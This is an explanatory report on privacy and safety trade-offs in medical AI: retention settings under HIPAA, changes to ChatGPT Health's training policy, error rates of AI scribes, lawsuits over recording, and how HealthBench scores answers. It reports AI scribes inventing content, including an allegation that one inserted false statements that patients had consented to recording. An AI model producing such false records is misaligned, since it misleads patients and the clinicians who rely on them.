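Hospitals and lenders can often lawfully send real records to an outside company for testing, but the company may not want them. Suppose the Ohio hospital's chatbot runs on an OpenAI language model. Under a BAA, HIPAA would let an OpenAI engineer read the warfarin exchange to help repair the chatbot, but OpenAI's terms would normally prevent this. If the man had asked ChatGPT the same question at home, outside HIPAA, a policy dated November 2026 would let OpenAI train on the conversation unless he had turned off training.

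### The settings a hospital's vendor must use

The vendor's software sends each patient's message to OpenAI through an API, which lets one company's program send prompts to another company's model and receive the answers. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in. But by default it copies prompts and answers into abuse-monitoring logs and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone could come to harm.

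Customers may not send PHI under that default. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which is part of the BAA, requires them to use one of two settings. *Modified abuse monitoring* keeps the text out of the abuse logs but lets the customer store conversations with OpenAI, for example so a chatbot can continue a patient's earlier conversation. *Zero data retention* also stops OpenAI from storing conversations for the customer, on the API functions that support it. Under either setting, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse.

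The vendor has to check that the setting is active for every project that handles patient data. An engineer who replays the warfarin exchange from a test project where the setting is off breaks the contract, even though HIPAA might have allowed the test.

### What OpenAI would learn of the warfarin exchange

At 11.40 pm the vendor's software sends the man's message and his medication list together to OpenAI. The model writes its reassuring answer, and the software passes it on to him. With zero data retention, OpenAI then keeps neither what it was sent nor the answer. Before that, an automated classifier may screen the exchange for breaches of OpenAI's usage rules, and OpenAI may keep the result indefinitely. The result can include the type of classifier, the date, a count and a confidence score, but not any of the man's words or a summary of them.

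He has broken no rule, so the score would probably be low. The mistake is in the answer, and a classifier built to catch abuse would not necessarily detect the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. OpenAI's only record of the failure might be the date and a score close to zero.

OpenAI bans protected health information from support requests, including screenshots and attachments. If a pharmacist finds an error and the vendor asks OpenAI for help, the vendor has to send a de-identified copy or an example with an invented patient. If the dates in the medication list caused the error, it might not appear in either version.

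The default logs would probably not have helped much either. OpenAI keeps them to enforce its rules on misuse, and a reviewer would have no reason to open a log of a polite question about a swollen knee. Zero data retention therefore loses less medical safety information than it appears to. The greater loss is that OpenAI has no routine way to receive real failures that hospitals have found.

This matters because OpenAI could see patterns that its customers can't. Suppose fifteen hospitals, using different vendors, each have 20,000 conversations a month on the same model, and one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer. The model then gives 30 dangerous answers a month, about two at each hospital. If each hospital's quality team reads 500 conversations a month, the fifteen teams together have only about an even chance of finding even one. If three teams each found one in the same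 quarter, no one would know that the cases had a common cause unless the hospitals or their vendors shared their findings.

### Testing under these terms

The vendor can still store the exchange on its own servers, as its BAA with the hospital allows, and rerun it through the API after each update. It can't simply load the exchange into OpenAI's hosted evaluation tool, because OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* doesn't include that tool among the API functions open to PHI. The list does include fine-tuning, which means further training a customer's own version of a model. The pharmacist's corrected answer could therefore improve the hospital's chatbot without improving the model that OpenAI sells to everyone else.

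Unless the vendor has signed separate terms, OpenAI lets it use the protected settings only for traffic that contains PHI. Read literally, this rule requires a red team to send its invented cases through an ordinary project, where OpenAI logs them for up to 30 days. That is sensible, since invented patients have no privacy to protect, but the vendor then has to run two set-ups and confirm that the chatbot behaves the same way in both.

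If a red team attacks the chatbot through the patient project and sends hundreds of questions about fatal doses, the classifiers may record hundreds of apparent violations. OpenAI may respond to persistent violations by cutting off access and ending the BAA, and its staff can't tell a test from a real attack because they see only the scores. A vendor would be wise to warn OpenAI before testing.

OpenAI also makes customers responsible for monitoring their own users. The November 2024 version of its healthcare addendum already required customers to test the service for accuracy in their own uses, and to ensure that only people with the necessary licences or qualifications used the output in health care. A chatbot that answers a patient at night with no clinician present is hard to reconcile with that second requirement. The vendor would need either different terms or an argument that giving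 patients general information is not a health care activity. That argument would be hard to make when a patient asks about his own warfarin.

### HIPAA's demands and OpenAI's additions

HIPAA requires the BAA, its limits on the use of PHI, safeguards for the data and reports of breaches. A contractor has to return or destroy PHI only when the contract ends, so HIPAA doesn't require it to delete each message after answering.

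OpenAI's own history supports this reading. In 2024, customers could send PHI only to API functions that supported zero retention. By January 2026, OpenAI also allowed PHI in functions that store files and whole conversations, "even if data is retained" (OpenAI, 2026). HIPAA's basic rules for contractors had not changed in between. Retention is longer still for hospitals whose BAA covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations. OpenAI keeps their conversations for as long as the contract lasts, unless they delete them or choose a shorter period.

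OpenAI also added the ban on PHI in support requests, which the law doesn't require. The ban is a reasonable business decision. OpenAI probably prefers to keep PHI out of its ticketing system because every extra copy could leak, and the staff who handled it would need the right training and access controls.

A larger customer might negotiate an exception, such as a secure channel for failed answers. It would also need a clause allowing failures to be compared across hospitals, because the 2024 text does not expressly permit data aggregation or de-identification.

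### Private Safety Processing and Safety Retention

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a system for checking conversations that its staff can't read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing checks examine one exchange at a time, but some serious risks appear only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools might notice.

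*Private Safety Processing* looks for such patterns automatically. In the version for customers with zero data retention, the text stays in storage they control. OpenAI's software examines related exchanges there and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any alert. The customer gets the full alert and can look up the conversations behind it. The customer may choose to show OpenAI the text to appeal a decision.

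OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, after notifying the customers in writing, and replace it with one of two alternatives. Under *Private Retention*, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form for automated checks, and nobody reads it unless the law requires it. Under *Safety Retention*, which OpenAI may impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read whatever a classifier flags. Customers with a BAA can use PHI under either.

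| Setting | Where the text stays | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default (closed to PHI) | OpenAI's abuse logs, for up to 30 days | Staff who investigate abuse |
| Modified abuse monitoring | With OpenAI only if the customer stores it there | Normally nobody |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere at OpenAI | Normally nobody |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Nobody, unless the customer shares it |
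| Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, if a classifier flags it | Staff, for flagged text |

Safety Retention lets people read some conversations again, but probably not the ones a pharmacist would want reviewed. A classifier might flag a desperate patient's question about an overdose, and an OpenAI employee could then read one of the most sensitive messages in the hospital's log. The ibuprofen answer would still go unread because it doesn't resemble misuse.

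Private Safety Processing could be more useful in medicine if OpenAI or a hospital gave it a different classifier. Suppose the man had mentioned warfarin on Tuesday and asked about ibuprofen on Sunday, in separate conversations. Sunday's exchange would look normal on its own, but a check across both conversations could detect the danger of combining the drugs.

Somebody would still have to read the alerts. Across the 300,000 monthly conversations at the fifteen hospitals, a classifier that catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would flag 27 of the 30 dangerous answers and about 3,000 safe ones. If an update doubled the number of dangerous answers, the total would rise by only 27, while chance alone would make it vary by about 55 from month to month. OpenAI, which would receive only categories and severities, couldn't detect the change from the count. But a pharmacist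 at each hospital could read its roughly 200 monthly alerts in under seven hours, at two minutes each, and would find about two real failures.

So hospitals could do the reading themselves, which would take a modest amount of staff time, and OpenAI would learn whatever they chose to share. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia makes a similar point about security in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He argues that OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer, so zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

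Customers also have to trust that the software does only what OpenAI claims. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds privacy systems, proposes technical guarantees, including remote attestation, in which a computer provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a hospital that has checked one version has to check the next from scratch.

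Anthropic initially told business customers that it would retain their data for 30 days if they used its most capable models. It called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios. It expected customers to dislike the rule, and soon softened it with a plan to let those with zero-retention agreements hold the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards letting customers hold the data. Their arguments concern attackers, and neither company has offered hospitals an equivalent system for finding bad medical advice.

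### ChatGPT's health features and the law outside HIPAA

A patient at home deals with OpenAI directly. Since July 2026, American users of ChatGPT have been able to connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app, which ChatGPT can use when it answers. A federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, supports patients' right to send their records to apps of their choice. Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health providers, points out that HIPAA does not cover the records once they are in such an app. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* confirms that the company offers no BAA for the feature and does not intend it for clinical use.

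Privacy advocates sometimes overstate how little the law constrains OpenAI. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), an article excerpt posted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), claims that OpenAI is not a business associate and faces no federal constraint comparable to the one that stops a hospital from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. The first claim is true of consumer ChatGPT but not of the products OpenAI sells to hospitals. The second overlooks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

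The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. These are electronic records that can draw on several sources and that a person manages or controls. ChatGPT's health feature seems to qualify. If an outsider obtains unsecured records without the user's permission, the company must tell the user and the FTC. The FTC also treats a company's own unauthorised sharing as a breach. In 2023 it used the rule against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had passed users' health information to advertising platforms. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

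The breach rule restricts disclosure, so it barely applies to a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats, unless the model later reveals them. For training, the FTC relies more on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it hold companies to their promises. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition models that the company had built with users' pictures. In 2024 it warned AI companies that they could be breaking the law if they quietly rewrote their terms to allow new uses of data they had already collected.

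Washington state's My Health My Data Act goes further. A company may collect or process a consumer's health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide what the consumer asked for. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. Consumers can also have their data deleted, and can sue. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that both laws may cover the information people give the health feature. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* contains disclosures for Washington and states with similar laws.

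If the man lived in Seattle, OpenAI could process his medication list to answer his question, because he asked it to. It is harder to argue that OpenAI needs to train next year's model on the conversation to answer him. If the training isn't necessary, OpenAI would need his consent, and a training setting that is on by default may not count as a clear affirmative act. OpenAI could reply that he chose to connect his records after receiving a notice about training, but a court might want evidence that he agreed to the training itself.

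### How OpenAI's promise on training changed

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on 7 January, described a separate space inside ChatGPT, with its own memory, for a small group of early users. OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products, on conversations in that space, whether or not the user had connected any records. If somebody raised a health question elsewhere in ChatGPT, it would suggest moving there.

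Users with access to the health space held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the announcement of the wide release on 23 July. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, and changed its promise to cover the records instead of the space. It promised not to train its foundation models on the records or on conversations that used them, regardless of the user's training setting. Health questions that did not use connected records followed the ordinary setting. The same promise was still on an OpenAI help page in September or later.

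In its privacy notice of 19 November, OpenAI withdrew part of that promise. It still promises not to train foundation models on the synced records themselves. But depending on the user's settings, it may now improve its models using conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them. OpenAI says the purpose is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant.

| Date in 2026 | A question answered with connected records | A health question answered without them |
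|---|---|---|
| 7 January | No training | No training if the user asked it in the health space; otherwise the user's setting decides |
| 23 July | No training, whatever the setting | The user's setting decides |
| 19 November | The user's setting decides | The user's setting decides |

Excluding medical records from training protects users less than it seems to, because conversations about those records may still be used. If ChatGPT reads the man's file and replies, "You restarted warfarin on 4 March, four days ago", OpenAI does not train on the file but may train on the reply. To prevent this, he has to turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT's data controls, a setting that also covers his chats about recipes or homework. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, describes OpenAI's general rule for consumer chats as allowing training unless the user opts out.

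OpenAI does not say in the notice whether the new rule covers conversations from before 19 November. Somebody who connected their records in August had a promise that the setting would make no difference, and may have left it on for that reason. Training on that person's August conversations would come close to what the FTC warned about in 2024. Applying the rule only to new conversations, after a prominent notice, would be much easier to defend legally.

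According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Anthropic lets subscribers connect health records to its model Claude and has stated that it does not train on their health data. OpenAI made about as strong a promise in July, so a comparison of the two companies can go out of date within months.

### Strict limits and unread failures

The day after the January launch, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, argued in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that only OpenAI's own promises bound the company and that it could change its terms at any time. Her account leaves out the FTC and the state laws, but the November notice largely supports her point about the terms. A user who chose ChatGPT for its promise on training had the July version of that promise for about four months before OpenAI weakened it.

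Strict limits on what OpenAI may read, keep and train on could also make its chatbot's answers safer, because people who don't trust a chatbot may leave things out. For example, a man who hides his heart condition could be told that ibuprofen is fine by a model that would have warned him about it if he had mentioned the condition.

The drawback is that many failures would go unstudied. OpenAI reported in July that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question and one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, that would be 30,000 dangerous answers a week. Some would come from misreading a connected record, such as a medication list with two dates in it, and OpenAI can't find those errors by studying conversations without records. It can test for them with invented records, and it employs doctors to write and rate test cases, but the doctors can only test for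 problems they think of. OpenAI can't rely on complaints either, because people who follow dangerous advice may not know it was wrong.

Reading a failed exchange and training on it carry different risks, though both sides tend to treat them as a single permission. Training on the exchange could leave the man's details in a model that millions of people use. Having one clinician read it under strict access rules would tell one stranger about his heart valve. Much of the safety benefit comes from reading, because the clinician can identify the error, write a case about an invented patient with the same drugs and the same pattern of dates, and delete the original. OpenAI could then train on the invented case.

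The January promise covered training, and the July one also covered targeted advertising. Neither ruled out review by a clinician, though users might reasonably object if OpenAI had not told them that people might read their conversations. Asking separately for permission to review health conversations and permission to train on them would resolve that objection. Even then, if each failure took half an hour to rewrite, rewriting 30,000 a week would take 375 full-time clinicians, so OpenAI could do it only for a sample.

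## AI note-taking in consultations: checking errors after the recording is deleted

Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to the visit and drafts the doctor's note. A spoken consultation leaves no record unless somebody makes one, whereas a clinician can reread a typed chat when an answer goes wrong.

Suppose the man with the swollen knee sees a doctor on Monday afternoon. The doctor asks his permission to use an AI scribe, and a phone on the desk records the visit. A speech-recognition model turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a draft note. The doctor reads, edits and signs the draft, which then goes into the man's chart.

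The AI's draft note says the patient "denies hitting his head", although nobody asked him. The question matters because he fell while taking warfarin, and a blow to the head could cause bleeding inside his skull. The draft also omits the two ibuprofen tablets he took on Sunday night. If the doctor is running late and signs the note uncorrected, the next doctor has little reason to ask about either. A reviewer with the recording could find both mistakes in a few minutes. Without it, the reviewer has only a plausible note and what the doctor and patient remember. Keeping the transcript is only a partial substitute, because the speech-recognition model may have added the invented words.

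### Whisper and Nabla in 2024

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, sometimes wrote sentences that nobody had spoken. More than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based scribe from the company Nabla, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The company erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with the recording. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by Tom's Hardware.

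Researchers found the problem in recordings that had been kept. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied a false authority, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. Consultations also have pauses, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

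Applying that 1% to Nabla's 7 million visits would be a mistake, because the speakers were different and Nabla had modified the model. Nobody can work out the right figure because the audio is gone. Nabla replied that it had spent three years and $5 million annotating 7,000 hours of medical visits and training its own version of Whisper to suppress invented text. It also pointed out that its software extracts facts from the transcript for the note rather than copying the transcript into the chart. Both measures are sensible, but the first required recordings of visits.

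The fault persisted after the news story. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large version of Whisper produced text for 87% of clips containing no speech. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut that to 27%.

As with chat messages, HIPAA doesn't require audio to be deleted immediately, but there are good reasons to do so. A recording captures remarks that no doctor would write down, such as a complaint about a daughter's drinking. Recordings are also hard to de-identify, because Safe Harbor's list of identifiers includes voiceprints.

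### Error rates, with and without a recording

Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by recording actors. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) staged eight consultations in a mock surgery in Bristol and gave the same audio to seven products. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 142 consultations without real patients, replayed the audio to two products and gave a third the transcript. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) instead studied real visits at the University of California, Davis, where doctors scored the AI drafts from their own visits.

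| Study | Notes checked | What reviewers compared them with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | 8 acted visits, 7 products | A transcript that people had checked | No product was error-free; 83.8% of errors were omissions |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from 3 products | The transcript | 31.3% of notes had at least one verified error |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits | Apparently the doctor's memory, typically about four hours later | Omissions in 18% of notes, inventions in 11.5% |

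The Davis figures come from ordinary practice but include only the errors that doctors noticed. The doctors judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. Reviewers could check every word of the acted visits, but the Bristol visits averaged seven minutes and followed a brief, so they may not resemble an appointment with a confused patient and relatives who interrupt.

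Invented details were rarer than omissions in Bristol, but doctors rated 18.8% of the invented details as severe errors, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. Omissions still made up 60% of the severe errors because they were more common.

The errors that Fox and colleagues list would be hard to spot from the note alone. One product recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two products included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

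The 31.3% figure also depends on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues used AI models to propose errors and then to challenge them. When instructed to reject every error they defensibly could, the challengers upheld 9.3% of a sample of proposed errors. Under a lenient instruction, the same model upheld 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians who checked small samples agreed with nearly all the errors that survived the strict version, so the 31.3% is unlikely to consist mainly of false alarms. It probably misses many omissions, though, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper, found that AI reviewers do little better than chance at detecting what a note leaves out.

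Error rates look much smaller when counted per sentence. In the largest such study, which Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.9853^20, or about 26%. If errors cluster in a few notes, the share of notes affected would be lower.

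Doctors' own notes also contain errors. One vendor's study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, reported invented information in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI versions scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) and clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). A hospital that gave up AI scribes because of their errors would therefore still have some errors in the notes its doctors wrote.

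A note can also match the English conversation and still be wrong because the interpreter made an error. In simulated visits reported in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs the patient's words in the original language.

### What a doctor's edits can teach

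Each time a doctor edits an AI-drafted note, the vendor gets human feedback without asking for it. If the doctor deletes "denies hitting his head", the original and edited notes form a preference pair in which the doctor preferred the edited one. But to interpret that preference, the vendor also needs the prompt, which here is the conversation. If it has deleted both the audio and the transcript, it knows that the doctor removed the statement but not whether the statement was false or merely unnecessary.

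Many edits probably aren't corrections. The Davis doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they scored, but in a larger set of 960 notes, they left only 14.9% unedited. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. That range more likely reflects differences in writing habits than in how often the software failed.

Other edits add facts that nobody said aloud. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that therapists base some of a note on watching and handling the patient, on measurements or on the chart. The man's doctor might feel his knee and add "warm, with fluid". A vendor that treats this as a correction could train its model to write examination findings without evidence, which is the error Fox and colleagues found in the telephone consultations. If the vendor still had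 the recording, it could check whether the software had missed something said aloud or the doctor had added something unspoken.

An error that the doctor overlooks does the most damage to this kind of feedback, because the signed note then counts as approval of the error. According to the same paper, doctors are probably less likely to notice missing information than a visible mistake. Fewer edits could therefore mean that the software has improved or that doctors have stopped reading closely.

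A vendor can estimate how many errors doctors miss if a second person checks some drafts against the audio. For example, if a reviewer finds 80 errors in a batch of drafts and the doctors had already fixed 48 of them, the doctors caught 60% of the reviewer's errors. If the doctors fixed 60 errors in the batch altogether, the true total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The doctors and the reviewer found 92 between them, so both missed about eight. This assumes that errors the reviewer finds are no easier for the doctors to spot than the rest. In practice both will catch the glaring ones, so the real total is probably higher.

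### Lawsuits over recording

Keeping audio is also a legal risk, particularly if patients never agreed to be recorded. In late November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, for using a scribe made by Abridge. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo learned of the recording only when he read his notes from a July visit. He estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. ArcaMax reports that the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million.

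Saucedo also alleges that the software inserted false statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". The audio of his July visit might show whether anyone asked for his consent. Sharp allegedly told him that the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. On that schedule, it would have been deleted before he sued, unless someone had preserved it.

Other patients have brought similar claims. Holland & Knight (2026) lists a second case in the California state courts, *Stewart v. Kurien*. In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court (TechTarget) under wiretapping and state privacy laws (HIPAA Journal, *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations*). In November, O’Brien (2026) reported a Pennsylvania case in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*. News also emerged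 that month of a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, in which parents allege that Abridge used recordings to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on the merits by early December 2026.

Two rulings outside medicine favour the patients at this early stage. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let recording claims proceed against the maker of an AI assistant that takes pizza orders. *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (Duane Morris, 2025) reports that the judge adopted a "capability" test, under which a vendor can count as an outsider to the conversation if it can use the recording for its own purposes, even if it never does. A year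 later another California judge allowed interception and eavesdropping claims against the note-taking company Otter.ai to proceed, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026).

If courts apply the capability test to scribes, a hospital that lets its vendor learn from recorded errors will be easier to sue than one whose vendor cannot use the audio. This gives lawyers a reason to recommend deletion, but valid consent would address the same risk and keep the recordings as evidence.

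Patients may also struggle to get a recording that still exists. In August 2026 a trial judge in Washington state ruled against Gail Raphael, who wanted the audio of her telehealth visit. According to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge held that the clinic used the audio for an "administrative purpose", which exempts it from the state's records-access law. The American Medical Association had supported the clinic, comparing such audio to dictation and handwritten notes. The comparison is weak when the dispute is about accuracy, because a doctor's handwritten notes contain only what the doctor chose to write down. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it leaves Washington patients who suspect an error largely dependent on the clinic to check the recording.

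### Three ways to keep recordings

A hospital could delete every recording immediately, keep them all for a short time, or keep a small sample from patients who agree. To compare these options, suppose a hospital group records 20,000 visits a month and 2% of the signed notes still contain a serious error. Each month, 400 notes would have serious errors, and reviewers would have time to listen to 200 visits.

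| Policy | Recordings held at any time | Errors the hospital can find |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | Almost none | Those that somebody remembers or that make the note implausible |
| All visits for 30 days | About 20,000 | About 4 a month from random checks, plus any that patients report in time |
| 200 consented visits a month, each kept for a year | 2,400 | About 4 a month, with the chance to test later versions of the software on the same visits |

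Deleting the recording immediately gives patients the best protection against theft and snooping employees. But it leaves the hospital without a reliable estimate of its error rate, and a patient who disputes a note has no recording to support their account.

The 30-day window is the best of the three for individual patients, because the hospital can check any disputed note against the audio during that time. Reviewers can also find more than four errors by targeting suspicious notes, such as those signed within seconds. But a thief could take 20,000 conversations, and if an omitted symptom becomes important six months later, the hospital can no longer check the recording.

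The sample puts about an eighth as many conversations at risk. After a year, reviewers would have found about 48 serious errors in 2,400 visits, which would put the true rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. The vendor could run each update on those visits to see whether old errors had returned. However, the patients who agree may be unusual, and the sample doesn't help someone outside it who disputes a note.

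The sample of recordings deserves its legal protection only if patients give meaningful consent. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente told The Markup that the consent process there doesn't cover how long the company keeps recordings, where it stores them or who has access (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026). A patient asked to leave a recording on file for a year would need to know all three, and should be able to refuse and still have the scribe write the note.

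The hospital could also keep every recording for seven days and the sample for a year. It would then hold about 7,000 recordings at a time, roughly a third as many as under the 30-day policy. Seven days is plenty of time to check the notes doctors sign, but many patients won't have read theirs by then. The hospital could send each patient the signed note with the deletion date, and keep the audio if the patient questions anything in the note.

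## HealthBench and red-teaming events: doctors and invented cases in place of patients

A developer that can't keep patients' words can ask doctors to help invent cases instead. OpenAI has done this on a large scale with a test called HealthBench, and two research groups have brought doctors and engineers together to look for dangerous answers. Doctors know which mistakes hurt people, and publishing invented cases doesn't reveal any patient's history. However, such a test can include only the problems its writers think of.

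### How OpenAI built HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, some with ordinary people and some with health workers. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came from synthetic generation and from human adversarial testing, or red-teaming. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Doctors wrote the 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, about ten for each conversation.

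OpenAI said it wanted a test that resembled real use, followed doctors' priorities and left current models room to improve. It did not list privacy among these aims, but using invented conversations avoided a privacy problem. Anyone can download HealthBench, so 5,000 real conversations would have needed de-identifying before release.

The conversations fall into seven themes. The two largest, adapting to local health systems and answering under uncertainty, each make up more than a fifth of the test, and emergencies make up just under a tenth. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that HealthBench focuses on situations outside health systems. It is therefore better suited to testing a chatbot that answers someone's questions at home than a hospital chatbot that also reads the patient's chart.

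### Scoring an answer

Each criterion carries points. They are positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should not. The score is

score = (points for every criterion the answer meets) / (all the positive points available)

For the warfarin question, a doctor might write the five criteria below. The criteria and both answers are invented.

| Criterion | Points | A short, safe answer | A long, dangerous answer |
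|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him not to take ibuprofen | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Asks whether he hit his head | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Tells him to ring the clinic that manages his warfarin | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Says ibuprofen is fine with food | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total, out of 30 | | 10 (33%) | 10 (33%) |

The two answers get the same score, although only one could make him bleed. The chatbot's original reply, which met only the last criterion, would score −33%.

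Averaging makes dangerous replies even harder to notice. Suppose a model usually scores 60%, but in one conversation in a hundred its reply scores −33%. Those replies lower its average by about 0.9 points. If an update doubled their number, the average would drop by another 0.9 points, but slightly more thorough answers elsewhere could easily offset this. Thoroughness counts for a lot because 39% of the criteria concern completeness, compared with 33% for accuracy, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public copy of the test in a British government code collection. A hospital that cares mainly about dangerous advice would do better to count how often a model triggers the worst negative criteria than to look at the overall score.

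### A model as grader

A doctor who spent 30 seconds on each criterion would need about 400 hours to grade one model. OpenAI instead uses another model for grading. This grader receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and outputs whether the reply meets that criterion.

GPT-4.1, OpenAI's first grading model, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more doctor, but its grades may still be wrong, because doctors often disagree about what a good answer should contain. For a firmer standard, OpenAI built a smaller test, HealthBench Consensus, from 34 important behaviours on which doctors strongly agreed. It contains 3,671 conversations.

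Inspect Evals checks a grader by comparing its verdicts with the doctors' majority view on more than 60,000 examples, using macro F1. Simple agreement would be misleading. If doctors judged 80% of criteria met, a grader that always answered "met" would score 80% and detect no failures. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria it finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "not met". The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which averages to 0.44.

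Inspect Evals tried three inexpensive graders and found no significant difference between them on this measure. But when it retested older models with one of the graders, GPT-4o mini, using 250 conversations per run, some results differed widely from OpenAI's. On the Consensus test, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had error rates of about 20%, compared with 8% in OpenAI's results. On a set of especially hard conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in OpenAI's results.

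So strong results got worse and weak ones got better, as would happen if the grader made random errors. If a grader gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, a model that really meets 92% of its criteria appears to meet 84%, and a model that meets 2% appears to meet 12%. Other things had also changed, including the sample and the version of Gemini, so the grader may not explain the whole difference. A hospital comparing two chatbots should grade both itself with the same grading model, rather than compare its own result for one with a published score for the other.

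### What the scores mean

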